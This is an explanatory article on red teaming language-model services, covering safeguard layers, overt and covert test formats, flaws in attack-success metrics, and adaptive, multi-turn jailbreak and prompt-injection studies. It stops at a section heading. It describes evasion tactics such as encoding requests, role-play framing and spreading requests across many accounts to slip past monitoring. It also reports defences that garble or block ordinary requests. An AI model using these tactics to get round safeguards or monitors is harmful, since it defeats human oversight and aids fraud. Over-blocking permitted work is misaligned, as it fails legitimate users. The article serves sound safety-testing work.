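# Open and Covert Formats for Red Teaming AI Systems Against Jailbreaks and Misuse

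## What red teams attack and who defends it

Red teaming is attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find out how its defences fail. AI companies, government institutes and outside contractors now do this to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to the online services that run on them. They want to learn, before anyone tries it, whether a person with bad intentions could get help with a fraud, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In overt exercises, the staff who defend the service know about the test and may work alongside the attackers. In covert exercises, senior management has approved the test but the defending staff do not know about it. The choice affects what an exercise can find because the defences include people as well as software.

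### Jailbreaks and misuse

A jailbreak is an input, or a whole conversation, that gets a model to produce something its safeguards should refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe the usual kind as a transformation, in which the attacker changes the form of a forbidden request but keeps its aim. For instance, the attacker might add an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", or rewrite the request in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits.

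A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets a model to answer most or all requests in a forbidden area. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines it more strictly as a function, automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into an input the model answers as it would with no restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship model, gives a reason to worry more about universal jailbreaks than about isolated failures. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so one answer would help little, while a universal jailbreak would supply answers at every step. Universal jailbreaks are still a problem. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*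 reports one that drew cyberattack assistance from GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and cites research that found tens to hundreds of them in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques.

Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to cause harm, and it need not involve a jailbreak. For example, a swindler planning a fake charity raffle might ask a chatbot for a ticket layout, a warm paragraph about a children's hospital, and advice on what to charge per ticket. No sensible safeguard would refuse these requests, since any school fundraiser might make them too. OpenAI describes a more serious version in its threat model for cyberattacks, in which a user combines individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools into a harmful workflow.

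A jailbreak can also be harmless. Suppose a user asks for an obscene limerick about his own cat and the model refuses. He then tells it to answer as a drunken sailor in a play, and it writes the limerick. This is a jailbreak by any definition. A red team that looks only for jailbreaks will therefore miss cases like the raffle, while treating every jailbreak as dangerous will lead a team to overstate the risk of the limerick.

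### One request through the service

"Safeguards" is the collective name for everything a developer puts in the way of misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides them into system safeguards, which stop a person who has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system; access safeguards, which keep that person off the system altogether; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two working as attacks change. (The institute is a government body that tests leading AI models.)

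Suppose the raffle swindler now asks outright for a forged charity registration certificate. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer's service that resembles real ones. In it, an input classifier first checks his request. This separate model immediately blocks requests it classifies as harmful and logs the incident. If the request passes, it goes to the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse such requests. If the main model answers anyway, an output classifier checks the request and the answer together and can block the answer before the user sees it.

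According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company's classifiers are versions of its Claude model, and several can run at once, each detecting a particular type of harm. For Astra, OpenAI adds activation classifiers, which monitor patterns in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). When those patterns suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the response while a second check runs. All of these layers act within seconds or less, while the user is still waiting.

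If the swindler rewords his request a few times and gets his certificate, the remaining layers of defence look at his account, and they are slower. In the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, and further ones to a warning and then a ban. If the record is bad enough, a human reviews it and reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for him to return under a new name. OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* says that trained staff assess a flagged account in context, including the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time, because automated systems can pick up a signal without capturing intent. Account review also has the best chance of exposing the original raffle, because its three requests are innocent individually and someone or something has to look at them together to find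 the evidence.

The last step is repair. The hypothetical developer collects jailbreaks that its output classifiers caught, that people posted online or that outsiders submitted for a reward. It adds them to the training data and updates its models every 24 hours. Anthropic's published policy, in the August 2026 text reproduced by ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, commits the company to updating its classifiers with data from after-the-fact monitoring, incident response, red teaming and its bug bounty, which pays cash for reported flaws. Investigation and repair can take hours, days or longer, depending on the case.

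The slow layers handle a great many cases. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 of the bans. The total does not measure misuse, because it covers every kind of policy violation, including use from countries where the company offers no service. But at about 63,000 bans a day, human investigators can hardly have reviewed more than a small share, so the cases they see must depend heavily on what the automated systems flag.

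Many published jailbreak results cover only the fast defenses in this chain, or just one defense. OpenAI says the jailbreak tests in the Astra card attack the main model directly, without the safeguards that surround it in production, and so measure only one layer. Tests of the fuller system may still leave out bans. Clymer and colleagues would turn bans off in their main evaluation, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks and produces more erratic results. Their testers instead learn when they would have been banned and take a time penalty, and a second red team separately estimates how hard it is to get a new account.

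That is a reasonable way to estimate how much a ban sets an attacker back. It is much less useful for judging whether an investigator would have noticed the attacker, which is difficult to test when the investigator knows that the suspicious account belongs to a colleague. Unlike any test of the model alone, a covert test can examine this.

### Red, blue and the people who know

The red team is the attacking side. Clymer and colleagues define it as people with an incentive, usually pay, to safely show a developer that they can evade its safeguards. It can also be a program, such as GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI uses against its own models. The blue team builds, runs and repairs the safeguards and responds to abuse. A covert exercise also needs a control group, often called the white team, made up of the few people who know about the exercise, authorised it and can stop it. If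 the defenders detect the attack, only this group can tell them it was authorised.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the US military's formal use of "red team" to the Cold War, as early as the 1960s, when the red side modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and the blue side represented the United States. The practice of appointing an official opponent is much older, and *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) connects it to the Catholic Church's devil's advocates and to wargaming.

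Computer security adopted the idea as hackers turned professional. In the 1980s, governments and newspapers mostly portrayed hackers as criminals. In 1998, the US Senate invited members of the hacker collective L0pht to testify on security, and by the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders who reported flaws. A red team in this field typically tries to break into a particular network or building. Singh and colleagues distinguish this from penetration testing, which looks for exploitable weaknesses in a target's exposed surface, because a red team also examines the organisation's people and procedures, for example by checking whether anybody reads the alarm log.

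Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 and expanded its scope beyond security holes to include failures such as offensive or false content. According to Singh and colleagues, in 2022 Google DeepMind used one language model to write attacks on another, OpenAI brought in experts to probe its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic hired crowdworkers and let them decide what counted as harmful. Anthropic's exercise produced a public set of 38,961 attacks. Feffer and colleagues compared six such exercises and found little agreement on what red teaming should cover, how to run it or what to disclose afterwards.

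CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a typical AI exercise as testers prompting a model repeatedly with different strategies, and notes that most exercises treat the model in isolation from the system around it. Such an exercise has a red team and a target but, unlike network red teaming, no blue team defending during the attack. Some veterans of the older practice dislike the borrowed name. One told Singh and colleagues that his job "was not to attack models" but to tell a company that it needed a risk assessment.

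When an AI company has a blue team, it is often unclear who belongs to it. The term could mean the researchers who train the model to refuse, the engineers who build and tune the classifiers, or the investigators who review flagged accounts and ban people. Anthropic combines much of this work in its Safeguards team, which includes specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, and influences model training. The team also tests for harmful outputs, which is arguably red-team work.

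The distinction matters for secrecy because hiding a test from the investigators changes the result considerably, while hiding it from the model's trainers doesn't change how the finished model answers. The investigators' attention is part of what the test measures. "The blue team did not know" is therefore an incomplete description of an AI exercise unless it specifies which staff were not told.

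### Attack success rate

The most common metric in AI red teaming is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden result. If a tester sends 100 forbidden requests once each and the model complies with 20, the rate is 20%.

In practice, many studies try each request several times and count it as a success if any attempt works. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For a request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt, Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that sending the same request to the same model 392 times raises the chance of at least one success to 98%.

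Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a published comparison depended on that number. Huang and colleagues had reported an 89% success rate for their own attack and 31% for an established rival called GCG, but they used the best of 392 responses to each request for their attack and a single response for GCG. To see how much repetition alone could achieve, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model with a reputation for safety. With 50 tries per request and a setting that makes the answers more random, they reached 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that sophisticated methods gain surprisingly little over repeated plain requests.

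A judge, usually another model, also has to decide whether each answer counts as a successful attack, and judges make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the judge catches 90% of the successful attacks but also counts 30% of the failed ones as successes, so it reports a 60% success rate. On the second, those rates are 76% and 16%, so it reports 46%. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different errors on it.

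Even an accurate success rate doesn't measure severity, because it counts every success equally. The 160 requests above came from a set that its makers had labelled harmful, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and a success on it counts as much as a success on a request about a weapon. Of the set's ten requests on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case.

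Success rates also don't measure the effort an attack takes. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) reported that its researchers had jailbroken every system they tried, a success rate of 100%. Yet for some models the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, a large gain for defenders that leaves the success rate unchanged. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting how many harmful requests each tester fulfils against the hours spent, and by grading each answer on a scale from useless to as helpful as an unrestricted model's.

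Laboratory success rates leave out detection, and this omission matters most for covert testing. An attacker whose method works one time in a hundred will usually send dozens of failed requests before one succeeds, and a live service may log each one. A laboratory that never bans its testers can truthfully report a 98% success rate for an attack that would have gotten a real user banned on the fifth try.

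## Open and covert: who knows what

Whether a live service bans a persistent attacker depends partly on whether its staff expect an attack. Strictly, "overt" and "covert" describe only what those staff know about a test. People also use the words loosely for how much the attackers know about the defences, whether the two sides talk to each other, and whether anyone gave permission. These things vary separately. For example, a red team might have a full description of a chatbot's safeguards while the investigators who watch its accounts don't know a test is under way.

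### The standard definitions

The usual definitions come from section 2.4.2 of the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 manual for US federal agencies from the government's standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These definitions match the ones given earlier, with the organisation's "IT staff" as the defenders and "upper management" as the people who approve a covert test. In an overt test, the IT staff know about the test and consent to it.

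NIST gives overt and covert testing different purposes. Overt testing allows a comprehensive evaluation because staff can advise the testers on how to limit disruption. It also trains the staff, who can watch how someone gets around their defences. Covert testing examines how much damage an adversary could do. It tests the technical controls, how staff respond to what they believe is a real incident, and whether they know and follow the security policy.

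Covert testing is a poor way to compile a list of flaws. According to NIST, covert testers normally get in through the most basic weaknesses, and they don't try every control or every system. They also have to work slowly to avoid notice, which makes the test more expensive. The plan usually sets a stopping point, such as a certain level of access, so that the testers can show that damage was possible without causing it.

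Overt testing is cheaper, safer and more common. Covert testing gives a better picture of everyday security, because staff who know about a test are likely to be more observant than usual, which changes the result. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs attack tests on the live systems of large banks and other financial firms, requires secrecy for this reason.

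At an AI company, the account investigators are the "IT staff" who matter most. NIST notes that some organisations appoint a trusted third party to make sure the defenders check whether an attack is real before they retaliate. In a covert test of a chatbot, this person would stop an investigator from reporting a red-team member to the police.

The glossary entry for NIST's *Covert Testing* also requires the testers to use covert methods. Stealth and surprise usually go together, but they don't have to. In 2023 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, attacked a large federal organisation without notice. The red team reached its initial objectives by stealth, then switched to a wider and often cruder set of methods to attract the defenders' attention, so the later part of the exercise was still a surprise without being stealthy.

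### Four separate questions

NIST introduces its section on overt and covert testing as a discussion of what the testers know about the target in advance. It then defines both terms by what the IT staff know. The mix-up is easy to make, and the way to avoid it is to ask four questions about any exercise:

1. Do the defenders know that a test is under way?
2. Do the attackers know how the defences work?
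3. Do the two sides talk while the test is running?
4. Who authorised it?

Defenders can know about a test in varying detail. An investigator might know that her company runs tests, that there is one this month, that it began on Monday, or that account 4471 belongs to a colleague. NIST allows a covert test to come with a warning, so staff could know that an attack is coming and still not recognise it. The people running the test also have to know about it. The European Commission limits knowledge of a test to the control team, the firm's management body, the testers, the supervising authority and the company that supplies intelligence on likely attackers. It wants the control team to be as small as possible and the participants to refer to the test by a code name.

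Defenders and testers don't have to talk to each other during an overt test. For example, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends telling defenders to leave the testers alone and record which alarms go off, because defenders who know about a test can cut it short by shutting down the network as soon as they spot the testers.

Covert exercises often end with the testers and defenders talking. CISA's exercise lasted about eight months, and for three of them the red team met regularly with the organisation's staff to work on its findings. In the EU's financial tests, the defenders and testers must replay the attack together afterwards. The European Commission also lets them cooperate during the attack, as a last resort when the test can't otherwise continue. In one version, which it calls "catch-and-release", the testers resume after the defenders detect them.

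Who authorises a test varies more than NIST's phrase "upper management" suggests. US law lets CISA look for weaknesses in federal systems with or without the permission of the agency that runs them. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an exercise that the target, a critical infrastructure operator, requested. In the EU, public authorities decide which financial firms must undergo a test, and a control team within each firm manages it.

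Many AI services involve two companies, which complicates the question of who knows about a test. Suppose a bank's website has a chatbot that runs on another company's model. The bank's managers approve an attack on the chatbot, and the bank's security staff know about it. Investigators at the model's developer see only a customer sending abusive requests. The test is overt at the bank, but at the developer it is neither overt nor covert, because nobody there has given permission. The EU rules for finance account for this problem by allowing both the blue team and the control team to include staff from outside suppliers.

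### What the attackers know

ISACA treats secrecy and inside knowledge as separate settings, and says that testers can work at any level of knowledge with or without the IT staff being aware of them. In a black-box test, the testers get no inside information. In a grey-box test they get some, such as a rough map of the network or a list of machines to leave alone. In a white-box test they get everything they need. Black-box tests tend to take longer and cost more, because the testers have to find things out for themselves. White-box tests can be more devastating, because the testers know from the start what is valuable and where it is. (NIST also calls overt testing "white hat" and covert testing "black hat". These names sound like white-box and black-box but have nothing to do with them.)

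On a chatbot service, a black-box tester has an ordinary account and whatever the company has published. A grey-box tester might also get the hidden instructions the company gives the model, or a notice showing which layer of the safeguards blocked each request. A white-box tester gets the models themselves, including their weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Some attacks can't run without the weights. GCG, the established attack in the comparison of success rates above, uses a model's weights to compute text that jailbreaks it. To use GCG against a closed model, an attacker has to compute the text on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one.

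The level of access can also change during a test. If testers in an EU financial exercise get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", which is information or access that lets them move on to the next stage. Similarly, if testers of a chatbot had spent two weeks failing to get past the input classifier, the control group could switch it off for their accounts to find out how good the layers behind it are. As ISACA points out, a black-box test examines only the first line of defence, so a pass can give a false sense of security about everything behind it. It makes sense to begin with little access and add more, since testers can't forget what they have learned. NIST recommends testing from outside a network before testing from inside it for the same reason.

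The argument for telling attackers a great deal is older than computers. In 1883 the language teacher Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Sooner or later the enemy captures a cipher machine and learns its design. An army can replace a leaked key in a day, but it takes much longer to replace a design that thousands of people use.

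The same reasoning applies to a chatbot's safeguards. Suppose a company blocks scam requests with a secret list of forty phrases. Testers who don't know the list might struggle to get past the filter, and the company might wrongly conclude that it is strong. A swindler can work out most of the list in an afternoon by noticing which messages the service refuses. Testers given the list at the start would have exposed this weakness within minutes.

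The comparison with ciphers is limited because a chatbot's safeguards have no key that a company can quickly change to restore security after an attacker learns how they work. The UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every system it tried, and testers with full inside knowledge would presumably do so faster. A test that every service fails doesn't help anyone choose between them. In practice, secrecy gives developers some time, and a black-box test is a reasonable way to measure how much. Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason to run at least one test with well-informed testers, but tests that give testers less information are still useful.

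Kerckhoffs's argument has no bearing on whether to tell the defenders about a test, because he was writing about ciphers, which have no staff to warn. Safeguards that withstand testers with inside knowledge should also withstand strangers, who know less. But warning the investigators strengthens the defence, so their success is less reassuring, since they might have missed the same attack without the warning. If they miss it even with a warning, the company has a serious problem. A developer that wants a demanding test of its whole service should therefore give the attackers detailed information about the system without telling the investigators that a test is taking place.

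### Three formats and their names

Security companies sell combinations of these choices as packages. *Adversary Exercises*, Secureworks' service documentation, divides these packages into three formats.

| Format | What the blue team knows | Whose methods the red team uses | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative exercise, or "purple team" | Knows about the exercise and takes part | A prepared playbook of techniques common among attackers | Whether detection and prevention work, with time to tune them |
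| Adversary emulation | Unaware, except for key personnel; sometimes told which attacker to expect | Those of a real attacker known to target the organisation | Defences against a known threat |
| Adversary simulation | Unaware, except for key personnel | Its own, which nobody can attribute to a known attacker | Defences against an unknown threat |

This is one vendor's usage, and other organisations use the words differently. The closest usage is that of MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* help a red team behave like a specific hacking group. The team uses only the group's known techniques but has some freedom in how it carries them out. MITRE doesn't make secrecy part of the definition, so a red team could follow one of these plans with the defenders' knowledge.

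US government definitions use "emulate" and "simulate" more or less interchangeably. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* prints two of these definitions side by side. The government's committee on national security systems defines a red team as a group with authority to "emulate" a potential adversary, while NIST defines a red team exercise as a "simulated" attempt to compromise an organisation. NIST's current glossary entry for *red team exercise* keeps that wording and doesn't specify whether the defenders know about the exercise. CISA applied both terms to its 2023 attack, describing it as a simulation of nation-state operations and naming it the "Adversary Emulation Phase".

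A blog post from Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool for red teams, comes close to reversing Secureworks' labels. Its author describes adversary simulation as "inherently cooperative", with attackers who copy a particular adversary and reveal their methods to the defenders during the exercise or straight afterwards. He concedes that there is no standard definition, and that he has heard people use "threat emulation", "purple teaming" and "attack simulation" for roughly the same thing. Packt's textbook chapter *Creating an adversary emulation plan* also notes that adversary emulation has no clear definition.

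Secureworks' own categories overlap. Its *Collaborative Adversary Exercise* offers clients a playbook named "Ransomware Group Emulation Exercise", which copies a type of real attacker while the defenders look on. This is sensible, because whose methods the red team uses and what the blue team knows are independent choices. A company can also run an open exercise in which the red team invents its own methods. The most useful distinction Secureworks draws is between copying a known attacker (emulation) and choosing one's own methods (simulation). When an AI company announces that it has run an "adversary simulation", readers can't tell from the label alone whether the company's investigators knew about it.

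### A fraud ring in each format

Suppose six people run a family-impersonation fraud. They text strangers, pretend to be a son or daughter whose phone has broken, and ask for money to pay an urgent bill. They use a chatbot to write the opening texts, translate them and suggest replies when a parent gets suspicious. Most of the requests look innocent on their own, and the evidence is that a dozen accounts have together asked for hundreds of texts posing as a son or daughter with a new phone number. The company that runs the chatbot wants to know whether its service would catch such a ring. Whether the company chooses an open or a covert format, the red team never sends the texts to anyone.

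In Secureworks' version of the collaborative exercise, the red team carries out its playbook one action at a time. It tells the blue team when it took each action and which tools it used, then asks what the defences recorded. In the fraud exercise, a tester might write in the shared channel at 10:05 that account 3 has just asked for forty versions of the opening text. The investigators check whether the system logged the request, whether anything flagged it, and whether the flag reached a person. If the request was logged but not flagged, an engineer writes a rule to catch accounts that ask for many near-identical family messages, and the tester repeats the request to see whether the rule works.

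This way, the company learns exactly where detection fails and can test a fix the same afternoon. But it can't find out whether an investigator would have noticed the ring on her own, because a tester has just given her the account number. It also can't find out how many texts the ring would have collected before anyone noticed.

For **emulation**, the company needs a real ring to copy. In its *Adversary Emulation Exercise*, Secureworks researches real attackers, chooses one that targets the client's industry, and builds a scenario from its known methods. The chatbot company might use a ring it banned in the spring. Its records show that the ring opened accounts in batches of four, wrote everything in English before translating it into Portuguese, and never worked on Sundays. The testers reproduce these habits with new accounts, and only the control group knows about the test.

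The exercise measures whether the service recognises a ring it has caught before, how long that takes, and how many texts the ring gets in the meantime. Secureworks sometimes tells a less experienced blue team which attacker to look for. If the chatbot company did this, it would learn how well its investigators hunt for a known target, but not whether they would have started looking without being told.

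Either way, the result applies only to one ring's habits. Another ring that works on Sundays and writes in Portuguese from the start might get through easily. The records also contain only what the company saw, so if the ring had been doing half its writing on a rival chatbot, the copy would be missing that half. MITRE acknowledges a similar limit in its plans, which it built from public reports on hacking groups. Few of those reports describe how attackers chain their techniques together, so MITRE's staff had to fill in the sequence from their general experience of red teaming.

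In a **simulation**, the testers get a goal and choose how to reach it. The goal might be to collect five hundred usable texts and keep at least one account open for four weeks, the standard length in Secureworks' *Adversary Simulation Exercise*. The testers might present the messages as dialogue for a radio play, or spread the work over thirty accounts so that they request little through each one. The control group agrees the goal and limits with the testers beforehand, and the investigators don't know about the exercise.

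The company learns whether the testers reached the goal, whether and when the investigators noticed, and how they responded. It doesn't learn whether any real ring works this way, or how many other methods would have succeeded. If the testers fail, that shows only that one team failed in four weeks, and a real ring has no deadline. Comparing results from year to year is also difficult, because a new team would probably choose different methods.

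If the investigators banned every account on the second day and the company ended the test there, it would learn nothing about its later layers of defence. Secureworks encourages clients who remove the red team early to let it continue while the defenders only watch. In the chatbot's case, the control group would restore the accounts and tell the investigators about the red team. The remaining weeks would then be an overt test, and the company should report the covert and overt parts separately.

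### Cases at the edge

Suppose a developer hires a security firm and gives it ten ordinary accounts but no information about the safeguards. If the developer tells its own investigators about the test and which accounts are involved, this is an overt black-box test. It is black-box because the testers have no information about the safeguards, and overt because the investigators know about the test. If the developer tells its investigators neither, the same test is covert. The testers might never notice the difference, so their description of a test isn't enough to classify it.

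A public bug bounty doesn't fit either definition neatly. The whole company knows that strangers have been invited to attack, but an investigator looking at a suspicious account may not be able to tell whether its owner wants the reward or is trying to steal someone's savings. The bounty is overt if participants have to register their accounts. Otherwise, it resembles NIST's covert test with a warning, except that no manager has approved the particular attack or knows when it will happen.

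A student might spend a weekend trying to jailbreak a chatbot without asking anyone. Her attack would surprise the defenders, but even if she meant well, it wouldn't be a covert test in NIST's sense, because nobody with the authority to approve it had done so. To an investigator, the student, a hired tester and a member of the fraud ring could all produce the same log. If the investigator decides to take the matter further, the control group in a covert test hears about it and can step in before the case reaches the police, but the student has no such group.

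## What checklist testing misses

Checklist testing is the simplest way to test a chatbot's safeguards. A developer runs a fixed set of test cases, or works through a fixed list of harm categories, and scores the results. The attacks are all set before the test begins and don't change in response to what the chatbot does.

The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical set of 224 attacks in Korean, which the developer of the language model A.X K2 runs under the same settings on its own models and other companies'. The attacks came from the company's annotators and an in-house red-teaming event, and they cover five areas of harm, including malicious use and misinformation. GPT-5 uses a fixed rubric to judge from each response whether the attack succeeded. With the models' extended reasoning switched off, 27 of the attacks (12.1%) succeeded against A.X K2, compared with 59.4% against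 its predecessor, A.X K1.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a figure like 12.1% as an estimate of a probability. To say which probability, testers must specify what forbidden goals attackers have, what counts as success, and what resources and information they can use. In the Korean test, the 224 prompts represent the goals, and GPT-5's rubric defines success. The simulated attacker sends prepared text and never revises it. The score is a reasonable guide to how well such an attacker would do, but many real attackers behave differently.

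### Attackers who adapt

An attacker whose message fails will usually change it and try again. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference this makes in *The Attacker Moves Second* by attacking 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences guard against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model will read while working for another person, such as an email or a web page.

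All of the attacks repeat the same four steps: propose text, score how well it works, select the best attempts, and use them to write new ones. In the search version, one language model writes the attempts and another grades them from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries to the target. In another version, the attacking model also learns from its results through reinforcement learning, which rewards success. The researchers picked the method they thought most likely to beat each defence and checked the successful attacks by hand.

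The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. One of them, MetaSecAlign, trains a model to resist prompt injection. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out office and travel tasks, had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, while the search attack reached 96%. The table shows AgentDojo results for two other models, with no added defence and with each of four defences.

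| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard (a separate detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the model twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

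The fixed attack revealed a problem on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it worked 30% of the time without a defence. It never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search attack succeeded against that model 75% of the time without a defence and 47% of the time with Spotlighting. A developer who relied on the fixed attack would wrongly conclude that GPT-5 Mini was already safe and that Spotlighting made no difference. Once a model passes every item on a list, the list can't show whether a new defence helps.

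The comparison changes two things at once, because the fixed attack was a single template, while the search attack could both make hundreds of attempts and learn from them. Repetition alone can greatly raise a success rate, and the evidence that learning adds much to it is mixed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes attacks on monitors that read Gemini's internal activations, in which several rounds of adaptive rewriting worked no better than repeating the first round. In *False Floors* (2026), an attacker who used earlier results to pick one ready-made template succeeded 70.2% of the time, against 70.3% for an attacker with a fixed template.

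*SkillAttack* (2026) suggests the opposite. It tested attacks on "skills", the add-on packages that AI agents load for particular tasks. On the harder cases, fixed prompts succeeded less than 20% of the time, while an attacking program that revised its approach after observing the agent succeeded 56% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. One explanation for all three results is that attackers gain most from writing new text for the target. In that case, picking another item from the same list adds nothing new, and a single fresh rewrite may achieve most of what is possible before the attacker gets any feedback.

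The size of the gap is also uncertain. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports on three of the same defences, PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, with a smaller model. Fixed attacks had low success rates against them, while adaptive attacks had rates of up to 50%. Even this probably overstates the difference, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks ran on a subset of 40 vulnerable ones.

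Nasr and colleagues also recruited human attackers through a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. The gap is partly due to the number of people trying. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

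The contestants didn't know which defences they faced, and knowing can help an attacker. When the researchers gave the search attack full details of MELON, the attack's success rate against one model rose from 76% to 95%. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend that companies describe their defences to human testers, which is consistent with Kerckhoffs's argument.

### Harm that builds over a conversation

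A person can also work toward a forbidden answer gradually. Suppose a member of the family-impersonation ring chats with a model about how grown children text their parents, then asks for a short story in which a daughter loses her phone, and finally asks for just the daughter's messages. A list of single requests would include the blunt request, "write a text that tricks a parent into sending money", which the model refuses, but not a conversation like this one.

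In 2024, developers mostly tested defences against automated attacks that consisted of one message. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four such defences with experienced human red-teamers, who used a chat window to try to get answers to 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first tester only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch. A human reviewer and then GPT-4o checked the claimed successes, and if the human reviewer rejected one, a third tester could try the request.

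The researchers also ran six automated attacks on three of the defences and counted a request as a success if any of the six worked. People succeeded on 51.7%, 75.4% and 87.9% of the requests, compared with 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3% for the combined automated attacks. People succeeded on 70.4% against the fourth defence, a closed system called CYGNET, whose makers had reported 0% for several automated attacks. Nearly 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn.

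The automated scores were also a poor guide to which defence was stronger. They made CYGNET look safer than a defence called RR, but people broke CYGNET more often, by 70.4% to 51.7%. (The CYGNET comparison is loose because the automated figures came from its makers, who may have used different settings.)

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of longer conversations. The human testers could also adjust how random the model's answers were and invent tactics that none of the six programs contained. Li and colleagues never limited the testers to a single message, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from the extra turns and how much from human reasoning. They warn against treating the figures as a direct comparison between people and programs.

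Since then, some test sets have included longer conversations. In the Korean set, 78% of the attacks are multi-turn, with a median of six messages and a maximum of 78. Programs can also conduct such conversations. Li and colleagues had to leave out Crescendo, an automated attack that escalates over several turns, because its code was not yet public. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes tests with a version of Crescendo in which one model writes each new message, for up to 20 turns, and another judges whether the attack has succeeded.

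A recorded conversation is still a weaker test than a live one. Li and colleagues published the users' side of 537 successful jailbreaks, which other developers can replay against their own models. But the later messages in these conversations were replies to what one particular model had said. If another model replies differently, the next recorded message may not make sense, and a refusal is then weak evidence of how the model would respond to a person who adapts to its replies.

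### Requests and components outside the list

A checklist can cover only the harms that someone thought to include. A fake charity raffle would probably not be among them. Even if the checklist included the requests a scammer would make to set one up, it would have to mark compliance as the correct response, because the harm depends on who is asking and what they do next, and neither appears in the prompt.

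Lists of attacks also miss the harm that a defence does to ordinary users. Li and colleagues' testers found that certain trigger words made the RR model produce gibberish, and one complained that a general question about what doctors do could set it off. A judge looking only for harmful answers would count the gibberish as a successful defence. Nasr and colleagues report that PIGuard, the strongest detector in their tests, cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. A second list of harmless requests will catch this problem, but not the raffle.

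Other failures arise in the service around the model. On CYGNET's chat website, a mechanism that detects harmful content ends the conversation as soon as it triggers, but through the API, the connection that software developers use, the conversation could continue. Li and colleagues' testers worked through the API and succeeded on 169 of the 240 requests before the mechanism triggered. They succeeded on another 17 only by continuing afterwards, which raised the success rate from 70.4% to 77.5%. A checklist run on the website would miss those 17 failures, even with the same model and requests.

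Account monitoring is even harder to test with a checklist. Each test case is scored separately, so even if the checklist included every text that the family-impersonation ring requested, the score wouldn't show whether anyone had noticed the pattern across the ring's accounts.

### Training against the list

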